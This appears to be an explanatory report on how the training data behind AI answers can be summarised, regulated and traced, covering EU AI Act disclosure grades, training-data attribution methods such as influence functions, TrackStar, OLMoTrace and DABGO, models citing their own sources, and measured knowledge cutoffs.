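| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

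Ten of the 64 graded summaries received at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness, and none of them came from the largest laboratories. OpenAI's six summaries and Anthropic's eight all received a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

The developers at the top of the table built their models on data that they were already willing to describe in public, so they give up little by filling in the template. A developer can release a model's weights without opening its data. Anyone can download Phi-4, for example, but its summary has the worst grades of all. A developer can also get a high grade without open data. Bria, whose image models have a B+ and an A+, trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires relatively little disclosure.

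The researchers count the template's optional questions as mandatory to reward providers who do more than the minimum, so a summary could satisfy the law and still get a mediocre grade. In the January study, one evaluator scored the summaries and another checked the scores, which is less reliable than two people scoring independently.

Some published totals are also hard to reproduce. The researchers define the total as the average of the section scores. SmolLM3's five usefulness scores average 70 per cent, but its published total is 86. Bielik, a Polish model, has six scores that average 83 per cent, but its published total is 71. A difference of one grade between two models therefore means little, although the gap between Apertus and GPT-6 Astra is much larger.

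Blankvoort and colleagues assess usefulness to people such as copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work. A model graded A+ for usefulness can be wrong as often as one graded D.

### What developers must say about errors

The AI Act does deal with accuracy, but the information goes mostly to businesses and regulators.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build products on their models, so that those companies have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data, but not an error rate.

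Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the documents a provider must keep ready for the AI Office. For the most powerful models, those that pose a "systemic risk", these include evaluation results and the method for identifying limitations. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to answer requests for such documents, generally within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The code gives ordinary users no right to request anything.

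The strictest rules on accuracy apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how it was measured. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. For example, if a system for sorting job applications made more mistakes with those written in Polish, the provider would have to tell employers.

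This is close to the document imagined earlier, in which a developer publishes separate error rates for well-known and obscure topics. But the rules are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even then, they will not apply when someone asks a general assistant for a bridge's opening date.

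For now, the public's main source of information is the system card (or model card), a document that developers release with a new model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives two very different error rates for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the company's best model at the time. Without web search, the model answered about 40 per cent of questions wrongly on SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately difficult factual questions. With search, about 5 per cent of its responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT use contained a major factual error.

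Numbers like these give the base rate that a general caveat leaves out, but users still have to work out which rate applies to them. Someone who asks obscure questions without search is closer to the first figure, and someone who asks everyday questions with search is closer to the second. A system card also describes only the model and settings the developer tested, using tests the developer chose.

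When developers choose what to publish, they can leave out what users most need. In its lawsuit, xAI cites the model card for Grok 4 Fast as an example of information that really helps consumers. The tests xAI singles out measure political bias and how the model responds when asked for a wrong answer. They don't measure how often the model gives a wrong answer when the user wants a correct one.

### Rules for the model's own words

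Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with an automated system, but it does not require them to express doubt about an answer.

The United States has a rule that comes closer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies on putting the principles into their contracts. The principles bind companies only as suppliers to the federal government, and don't regulate what a model tells the public.

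The wording also covers only uncertainty caused by gaps or conflicts in the available information, such as disagreement between historians. The order does not clearly require a model to indicate uncertainty that comes from its own poor recall, for example of a date that every reference book gives correctly.

Developers set broader standards for themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, recommends expressing uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that hedged everything would never achieve the best outcome, so the ranking favours specific caveats over general ones.

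Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) says Claude should be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". This goes further than the federal principle because it covers the model's own confidence as well as the state of the evidence. If Claude met this standard, its caveats would satisfy most of the conditions for a genuine explanation.

Both documents describe the behavior the companies aim for in training, but neither is evidence that the models behave that way. No law requires the companies to measure how far their models fall short, although outside researchers have measured this.

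### What a summary can explain about one answer

Suppose again that a model gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened in a small town. A summary of the training data can sometimes explain why such an answer is wrong. If the developer stopped collecting data in 2025, the model cannot recall a bridge that opened in 2026. If the corpus contained almost nothing in the local language, the model probably saw few local sources. Unlike a general caveat, these conclusions apply to some questions more than others, and users can draw them without relying on the model's account of itself.

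The summary is little help for a bridge from the 1930s, because the European template covers the largest web domains in the corpus and a small county's website is unlikely to be one of them. Kandpal and colleagues found that models do worst on facts that appear in few training documents. The summary is therefore least informative about the obscure sources that matter most when a model is likely to be wrong.

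More detail would only partly solve this. Even if the developer confirmed that the county's road report was in the corpus, the model might not recall the date, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored. And if the model did give the right year, a published summary could not show whether it learned the year from the report or from another source, such as a newspaper or a local history.

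## Can an answer be traced to the training data behind it?

An experiment could show whether a model's date for the bridge depends on the county's road report. A researcher would retrain the model from scratch on the same corpus without the report, then compare the probability that each model gives to "1931". If the probability is much lower in the second model, the first model's answer depended on the report.

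A training document's influence on an answer is the change in the answer's loss when the model is retrained without that document. The loss is the penalty used in training, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. The answer is usually a fact, but it can also be a statement of confidence. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this retraining comparison the gold standard for training data attribution, but it takes a separate training run for every document. Nobody can do that for the billions of documents in a modern corpus, so researchers look for estimates.

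### A fact that a thousand documents state

Removing one document at a time would give misleading results for well-known facts, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a toy model chooses among 100 possible years for the bridge. If n documents in its corpus give 1931 and none gives another year, the model assigns 1931 a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 100).

| Documents that give 1931 | Probability of "1931" | Loss |
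|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.61 |
| 1 | 2% | 3.92 |
| 999 | 90.99% | 0.0944 |
| 1,000 | 91.00% | 0.0943 |

When 1,000 documents give the year, removing any one of them raises the loss by about 0.00009, so each seems irrelevant on its own. Removing all of them raises the loss by 4.5, and the model can then only guess the year. The thousand separate effects add up to only 0.09, about a fiftieth of that increase. When a single document gives the year, removing it raises the loss by 0.68.

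A low influence score may therefore mean that an answer's basis is so broad that no single document matters, rather than that the basis is weak. One remedy is to remove whole groups of documents, but this requires deciding which documents belong together, and the number of possible groups is enormous. Berdoz and colleagues describe attribution to groups of examples within a dataset as an open problem.

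The definition works better for rare facts, where the answer may depend on only one or two documents. These are also the facts that models most often get wrong.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example from a single trained model. Koh and Liang brought them to modern machine learning in 2017. The derivation needs a few symbols:

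- θ is the model's weights, and N is the number of training examples.
- z_m is one training example, and z_q is the query, meaning a prompt together with the answer to be explained.
- L(z) is the loss on an example.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases.
- H is the Hessian of the average training loss, a table with a row and a column for every weight. It describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

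Suppose training has found the weights with the lowest average loss, so the average gradient is zero. Now give z_m a small extra weight ε and train again. At the new minimum, the average gradient plus ε∇L(z_m) must be zero. If the weights have moved by a small amount Δθ, the average gradient has changed from zero to roughly HΔθ, so

HΔθ + ε∇L(z_m) ≈ 0, which gives Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z_m)

The loss on the query changes by its own gradient multiplied by this movement:

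change in L(z_q) ≈ −ε ∇L(z_q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m)

Each example originally had a weight of 1/N, so removing z_m means setting ε to −1/N:

change in L(z_q) when z_m is removed ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z_q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m)

A positive result means that the answer becomes less probable without the example.

The approximation is easy to check on a model with one weight, such as the average of 100 numbers, which is the value that minimises the sum of squared differences from them. If the average is 10 and one of the numbers is 30, the formula predicts that removing the 30 lowers the average to 9.8. The exact answer is 970 / 99, or about 9.798.

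The formula is much harder to apply to language models. For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which it generally hasn't. Even when the formula is accurate, it estimates the effect of removing one example, so it has the same problem with well-known facts.

### TracIn and TrackStar

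TracIn, a method from 2020, does without the Hessian. It starts from what happens in a single training step. A step on z_m with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z_m), which changes the loss on the query by about −η ∇L(z_q)·∇L(z_m). TracIn adds up these products over saved copies of the model from different points in training:

influence of z_m on z_q ≈ Σ η ∇L(z_m)·∇L(z_q)

The score is high when the two gradients point in the same direction, which means that learning from the training example also makes the answer more probable. Calculating the gradients for every passage in a corpus still takes a lot of computation.

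Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with billions of parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), and Ruis and colleagues did similar work in 2024. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) points out that these studies searched only a small sample of the pretraining corpus and covered fewer than 100 model outputs. Grosse and colleagues used either full gradients, which are too large to store for a whole corpus, or a compression that depended on the query, so each new query required recomputing the training gradients.

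Chang and colleagues built TrackStar to search everything. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. For each passage z, TrackStar computes

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

and scales the result to length 1. The influence score is the dot product of the passage's result with the query's. Each part of the formula solves a practical problem:

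- V estimates the typical squared size of the gradient at each weight. Dividing by √V stops a few weights with very large gradients from dominating.
- P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536, so that a computer can store one compressed gradient per passage and reuse it for every question.
- R stands in for the Hessian. It also reduces the importance of directions that the test questions share, so that a passage doesn't rank highly just because it resembles their standard wording.
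- Scaling to length 1 stops long passages from ranking highly merely because their gradients are large.

Scaling to length 1 makes a large difference. Chang and colleagues scored methods by how high each ranked the first passage that states the fact in question. A method would score 1 if that passage always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. Without the correction R, this scaling raised the score from 0.003 to 0.252.

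They also found that a method that works on a small set of sentences can fail on a large one. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 0.401 when picking out the right sentences from 300 distractors, but only 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences in one of their datasets.

### Influence and evidential support

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to compare evidential support with influence, which people tend to confuse. A document gives an answer evidential support when it states or implies the answer, and has influence when removing it from the training data would change the model's output.

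The researchers used 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with each of two text search methods that don't use the model being studied. BM25 looks for the query's words and gives rare ones more weight, while Gecko, an embedding model, compares meanings. A separate language model judged which passages supported the fact. To measure a passage's influence, the researchers trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

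| Method | Rank score for the first supporting passage | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Plain text search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In a second test, which used Wikipedia sentences already labelled as stating each fact, training on those sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 points for the text TrackStar retrieved.

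Many of the influential passages make an answer seem likely without stating it. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", and the most influential passage was the biography of a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, from which one could guess Dutch. Some results were noise. The top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit advertised a podcast about comics.

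An influential passage of this kind could explain an answer better than a supporting one. If users learned that the model based "Addis Ababa" largely on a first name, they would know that it was guessing and that they should check the answer. An article confirming the place of death would show that the answer is right, but not that the model guessed it.

The researchers also looked at 1,592 facts that the model got wrong. For 28.5 per cent of them, TrackStar found passages that support the model's answer, often because that answer is also right. Ricky Gervais, for example, is both an actor and a comedian. Far more of the passages only partly matched the names in the question or the answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations.

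The measure of influence favours TrackStar, though, because it is a training step and TrackStar's scores are based on the gradients that drive such steps. It also tests the effect of seeing a passage again, which can differ from the effect of never having seen it. A model that has already learned a fact thoroughly will learn little from another statement of it. Chang and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why fewer of TrackStar's passages state the answer for the most common facts. TrackStar's gradients come from the end of training, when the model has long since learned that Munich is in Germany. The results therefore show that the documents that influence an answer often differ from those that support it, but they probably understate how much the supporting documents contributed.

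The gap also narrowed as the models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained for longer. It may be smaller in today's largest models, but nobody has run TrackStar on one of those models and its full training corpus.

### Searching for the exact words

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data for word-for-word matches with pieces of a model's answer. It does not try to estimate how much the training data influenced the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for the institute's open models. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, this version searches all the pretraining and post-training text, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

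The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears in the training data and that isn't part of a longer match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match, so long matches with unusual words get the lowest values. The number it keeps is 5 per cent of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens.
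3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25 by their similarity to the prompt and answer together, and colours them by relevance.

The first step would be too slow if the program had to read the whole corpus, so the developers sort every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The program can then look up any stretch of the answer directly, and if the whole stretch isn't there, the longest partial match is next to where it would have been. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the matches and their documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on a computer without graphics processors.

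To test whether the documents were relevant, the developers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each one from 0 to 3, after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. The first document shown for each answer averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. So the documents are usually on or near the topic, but a relevant document may not have influenced the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

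### Why a match doesn't settle the matter

One phrase the tool matched, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," appears in ten of the retrieved documents, and the corpus may state the same fact many more times in other words. Removing any one of these statements would probably change very little. The model might even have learned the date entirely from documents that the tool doesn't show.

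In another example, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and the tool found one line of its working, a calculation that gives 210, in the post-training data. The model may have memorised that line, but a model that had learned the general method would have written the same one.

A document can also contain matching words without supporting the answer, for instance if it quotes a claim to refute it, so the developers encourage users to read the surrounding text.

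The lack of a match is not conclusive either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then collected 50-token passages whose second half a model could reproduce exactly when given the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could do this for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted the passages from the corpus and trained each model again from scratch, which most attribution research has to avoid.

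After the researchers removed every exact copy, the new models could still complete up to 40 per cent of the passages. The researchers then removed any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, and the figure fell to about 1 per cent. They also searched the original corpus for a random selection of the passages that the models could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one. The passages that the models could complete under the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

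This is the thousand-document problem in a real corpus. If deleting one version of a text doesn't change the model, the model may still have depended on the text, because other versions may have taken the deleted one's place.

The same researchers then designed training data that a search for matching words would miss. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, such as a post about how language models split up words, and made 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing many of the tokens with random ones. After a little training on these copies, even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce the post word for word, although each copy was missing half of the post's tokens. Ordinary corpora don't contain text damaged this way, but they do contain excerpts, transcripts with spelling mistakes and other imperfect copies.

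### Newer methods and how researchers tested them

Swapping the training example and the query in the influence formula doesn't change the result, because H is symmetric. One can therefore estimate how each document affected the answer by asking how training on the answer would change the model's loss on that document.

Berdoz and colleagues trace an answer to training data with a method called DABGO. It makes two copies of the model and trains one for ten steps to make the answer more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. It then measures the loss of both copies on every passage in the corpus. The passages where the two losses differ most are presumed to have influenced the answer. Ranking the passages doesn't require a gradient for each one, but both copies must process the entire corpus for each answer, which the researchers consider impractical for large commercial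 models.

Researchers tested DABGO, a method for tracing an output to training passages, on two small models with the 2019 GPT-2 design. One learned from 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other from 2 million tokens of old books. For four outputs of the second model, the researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. The loss rose more after removing DABGO's passages than after removing those chosen by TrackStar, BM25 or Gecko. This tests influence directly, but four outputs from a tiny model are limited evidence.

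Their larger comparison contradicts Chang and colleagues. It again used one extra training step, but on the ten highest-ranked passages together. On the Wikipedia model, DABGO's passages changed the answer's probability by an average of 77.7 per cent of its original value, and BM25's changed it by 57 per cent. TrackStar's changed it by 8.9 per cent, about the same as random passages (8.8 per cent).

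Berdoz and colleagues used whole sentences that the model had written, whereas Chang and colleagues used short answers to fixed prompts. Berdoz and colleagues also counted falls in probability as well as rises, and left out TrackStar's correction for the wording of the questions. That omission is unlikely to explain the result by itself, because in Chang and colleagues' study TrackStar still had more than twice BM25's effect without the correction. The ranking of attribution methods seems to depend heavily on the task and the model.

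Schoenegger and Roth (2026) provide more evidence of this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They compared 12 methods that use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words. They tested these methods on seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets, using 1,000 documents for each combination.

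Methods of different kinds agreed very little. The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. For methods of different kinds, accuracy exceeded 65 per cent only between the shared-word and embedding methods. Even plain and Hessian-corrected gradient scores had almost no correlation over the full list of documents, although the plain scores predicted the corrected ones well on pairs.

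Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain models to find the true influences, so their results can't show which method is right. But two methods that produce unrelated rankings can't both estimate the same quantity well. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make, for instance about whether a particular source shaped a model.

One way to know the correct source of a model's answer is to train the model on invented facts. In *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), the researchers had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and on rewritten versions of them, then asked questions that only this material could answer. An attribution method had to find the source of each response. To make this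 harder, they wrote decoys that keep an article's topic and style but omit or change the facts needed to answer the question. They also disguised some questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text.

The best method tested is a small network that learns from responses paired with their known sources. On articles outside its training set, it ranked a true source in its top ten 52.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for the strongest text search. On plainly worded questions, the network scored 77.2 per cent and the text search 55.7 per cent, but on indirect questions they scored only 17.7 and 12 per cent. The network needs thousands of examples with known sources, which don't exist for an ordinary corpus.

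Since the facts are invented, a model that answers correctly must have learned them from this material. But any version of the right article counts as a success, so the test doesn't establish which version the model relied on. It measures whether an article supports the answer, which in this setting is unusually close to whether the article influenced it. Li and colleagues therefore say that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim.

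A different approach is to design the model for attribution from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Before the model produces a word, a layer divides its internal state into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The score of each possible word is exactly the sum of their contributions, so the developers can calculate how much each concept added.

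Steerling's data attribution is a similarity search over about 11 billion chunks of training text. A separate model has converted each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a small network translates Steerling's internal state into the same form so that a program can find the closest chunks. Madsen and colleagues state that this is a proxy for influence, not a causal account. They report that the search finds the right chunk in its top ten 96.8 per cent of the time, but each query in that test was a chunk from the index, and the right result was that same chunk. The test shows that the index works, but it doesn't measure whether the chunks influenced an answer.

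| Method | What it finds | How researchers tested it | Model and training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Estimated influence | One more training step on each retrieved passage | 8 billion parameters; 160 billion tokens |
| OLMoTrace | The same words | Ratings of relevance | Up to 32 billion parameters; 4.6 trillion tokens |
| DABGO | Estimated influence | One more training step; retraining for four outputs | Two small GPT-2-style models; 230 million and 2 million tokens |
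| DataDignity's network | Evidential support | Invented articles with known sources | 1 to 8 billion parameters; 3,537 articles and their variants |
| Steerling-8B's search | Similar text | Whether a chunk could retrieve itself | 8 billion parameters; about 11 billion chunks |

The methods that cover the most text provide the weakest evidence that the text influenced an answer. DABGO is the only method whose developers checked it by removing documents and retraining, and they used a corpus of just 2 million tokens.

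### Who can trace an answer

Anyone can use OLMoTrace with the institute's models, because their training data is public. For ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, only the developer has both the model and its training data.

A large developer could easily search its training data for matching words. OLMoTrace's main search runs on one machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of disk space, and its developers note that it would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. Estimating influence is more demanding. TrackStar's index for 160 billion tokens takes up 87 terabytes, so an index for 4.6 trillion tokens would need about 2,500 terabytes if the passages had the same average length.

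Developers have other reasons not to make answers traceable. Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge that tracing can expose copyrighted text and personal information in a corpus. It would also reveal which sources a developer chose, information that xAI wants to protect as a trade secret. A developer could instead train a model to name its sources, but users would need a way to check whether it named the right ones.

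If a company releases a model's weights but not its training data, outsiders can still compute gradients for any document they have. A researcher with a copy of the county's road report could estimate how strongly training on it would push the model towards "1931", but couldn't tell from that estimate whether the report was in the training data.

Outsiders without access to a model's weights can give it the beginning of a text and see if it produces the rest. A long, exact continuation is strong evidence that the model trained on that text or something very close to it, because such a match is very unlikely by chance. A short answer such as "1931" isn't strong evidence of training on a particular text, because the model could have learned it from many different documents or guessed it.

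The remaining option is to look for support outside the corpus. Google's Gemini app can highlight parts of a response and show similar results from a web search. These results can help a reader decide whether the bridge opened in 1931. But the search covers today's web, so a page it finds may have appeared after the model was trained.

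## Can a model say what it learned and from where?

Outsiders can rarely trace an answer to its source, so a user might ask the model. Most assistants will name a book, give the date when their knowledge ends or describe how they worked something out. Current models are bad at naming the documents they learned from and only a little better at giving that date, but they can be surprisingly good at describing how they tend to behave.

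### Invented sources

A model that has answered from memory can easily make up a source when the user asks for one. A real journal, a plausible author and a suitable title are all likely continuations, even if no such article exists. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which early chatbots invented 86 per cent of their references, and in the worst case 91.4 per cent. The chatbots also misattributed 24 to 46 per cent of the references that did exist.

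Newer models invent far fewer references. Smith and colleagues found that nearly all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's references were correct. But they asked the model for literature on a topic, so any real work on that topic was an acceptable answer. Naming the source of a particular fact is harder, because the work also has to contain that fact.

Huang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On questions drawn from scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, yet it never cited the paper the question came from. It may sometimes have cited another paper that contains the answer, which this scoring would not count. On general-knowledge questions, 23 per cent of its citations to Wikipedia supported its claims.

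Wikipedia citations are also easy to guess, because an article's title is usually the name of its subject. A model that can't identify where it learned Dante's birthplace can still cite the article on Dante. Huang and colleagues think this is partly why a small model with no special training on sources did almost as well on the Wikipedia questions (20 per cent) as one trained on documents with their titles attached (24.1 per cent).

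### Training a model to cite

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for retaining its sources, so Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues changed the training in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They further trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each document mixes facts about several people and has an identifier made from their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" for a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston. Every fact appears in only one document, so every question has one right source.

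The researchers inserted the identifiers into the documents during this training. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions with a fact followed by an identifier, and tested it on the other half. The model had never practised citing those documents, so it could cite them correctly only if the earlier training had linked their identifiers to their facts.

The position of the identifier mattered greatly. Putting it once at the start or end of each document worked poorly, probably because the model learned to associate it with the whole document, while a question contains only one fact. When the researchers repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3 per cent of those correct answers. But the repetition lengthened the training text by about 80 per cent and made the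 model worse at predicting ordinary text. As a compromise, the researchers put the identifier at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it.

The researchers also checked whether the model was guessing identifiers only from the surname in the question. When two questions were about people with the same surname, the model's top ten guesses for one hardly overlapped with those for the other, so it was using more than the surname.

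The software let the model output only existing document identifiers, so it couldn't invent sources. But more than half of the citations for correct answers pointed to the wrong document, and a user can't tell whether an identifier is right without opening the document.

### From biographies to real documents

Huang and colleagues tried the same idea on 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and fictional articles, using titles as identifiers. Repeating the identifier had worked on the biographies but mostly failed on these documents. The biographies state each fact in a fixed form, whereas a question about a real document may paraphrase it or combine facts from different paragraphs.

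The researchers then had other language models write practice questions. Some were about a fact in a named document, and others required an answer that drew on several documents and cited them. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, on this material.

| Questions drawn from | Correct citations, 7B model with repeated titles | 7B model with practice questions | 3B model with practice questions |
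|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.5% | 30.9% | 23.9% |
| Web pages | 11.2% | 29.3% | 19.7% |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 32.6% | 20.0% |
| Fictional articles | 2.5% | 24.4% | 10.5% |

The practice questions helped the model use links that it might otherwise have stored but not used. In a separate experiment on the fictional articles, a model trained repeatedly on the articles with their titles attached named the right title 74.6 per cent of the time when given the full article, but only 6 per cent of the time when given just a question and its own answer. Adding practice questions raised these figures to 95.2 and 54.2 per cent. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between storing facts and recalling them.

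This training requires a lot of extra data. The practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus. At that ratio, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would need more than 40 trillion extra tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying the method only to sources worth citing, such as Wikipedia.

A correct citation also would not show where the model learned the fact. Qwen had probably trained on much of Wikipedia before the experiment began, and other pages repeat its content. The cited article may therefore support the answer without having influenced it. The fictional articles are the exception, because the model had nowhere else to learn their contents.

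For a user who only wants to check an answer, a good search is better than the model's memory. Huang and colleagues found that citing retrieved documents beat citing from memory when the search program worked well, but not when it worked badly. Combining the two was generally best.

### Listing everything and then stopping

A model that can't name its sources might still be able to indicate how much it learned about a topic. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the diaries of fictitious people. Each diary had one to eight numbered entries, each a separate training document. The researchers then asked for all of one person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry exactly and added none.

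Smaller models tended to recite a random number of entries, leaving some out or making up extra ones. Larger models with enough diarists to learn from usually recited the right number. The size needed depended on the type of model. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million parameters gave a perfect answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million. All the models did better when each person's entries were in a single document, so much of the difficulty was in combining separate documents.

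Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about these diarists, but there is a simpler explanation. When the researchers supplied a diary's second entry, the models continued with the third and then the fourth. A model may only need to learn, at the end of each entry, whether another one follows. It could then stop after the last entry without representing a total it could report in advance.

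The largest of these models had about 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models on the diaries repeatedly and didn't test whether they could still do anything else. Real topics are also less neatly organized than diaries, because a model learns about Dante, for example, from thousands of overlapping documents with no last entry.

### When a model's knowledge ends

A more common specific claim that assistants make about their training data is its cutoff date. Developers also publish cutoff dates, and researchers can measure one by finding the date after which a model's answers get worse.

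*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, which can differ between parts of the training data, and found that it was often far from the cutoff date the developer reported. The causes include old pages in recent web crawls and duplicates that developers failed to remove (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, *LLMLagBench*, 2025).

Pęzik and colleagues asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, choosing questions whose answers were hard to predict. They used a statistical procedure to find the dates after which each model's scores dropped, and also asked the models for their cutoffs.

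| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

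The procedure found at least one drop for 34 of the models. Of these, 19 gave a cutoff at least six months before their last drop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was off by two years. It gave September 2021, the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A lot of text on the web quotes that date, so the newer model may have learned to repeat what an older one wrote about itself.

The measured dates are also uncertain. Developers train some models to decline questions about recent events, and a model that declines gets the same low score as one that never learned the answer. The date also depends on the questions asked. Pęzik and colleagues put the last drop for Llama 3.3 70B in September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on monthly share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions in the United States. Its accuracy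 fell to chance for dates after the middle of 2021, but it still claimed to know the answers for dates up to early 2023.

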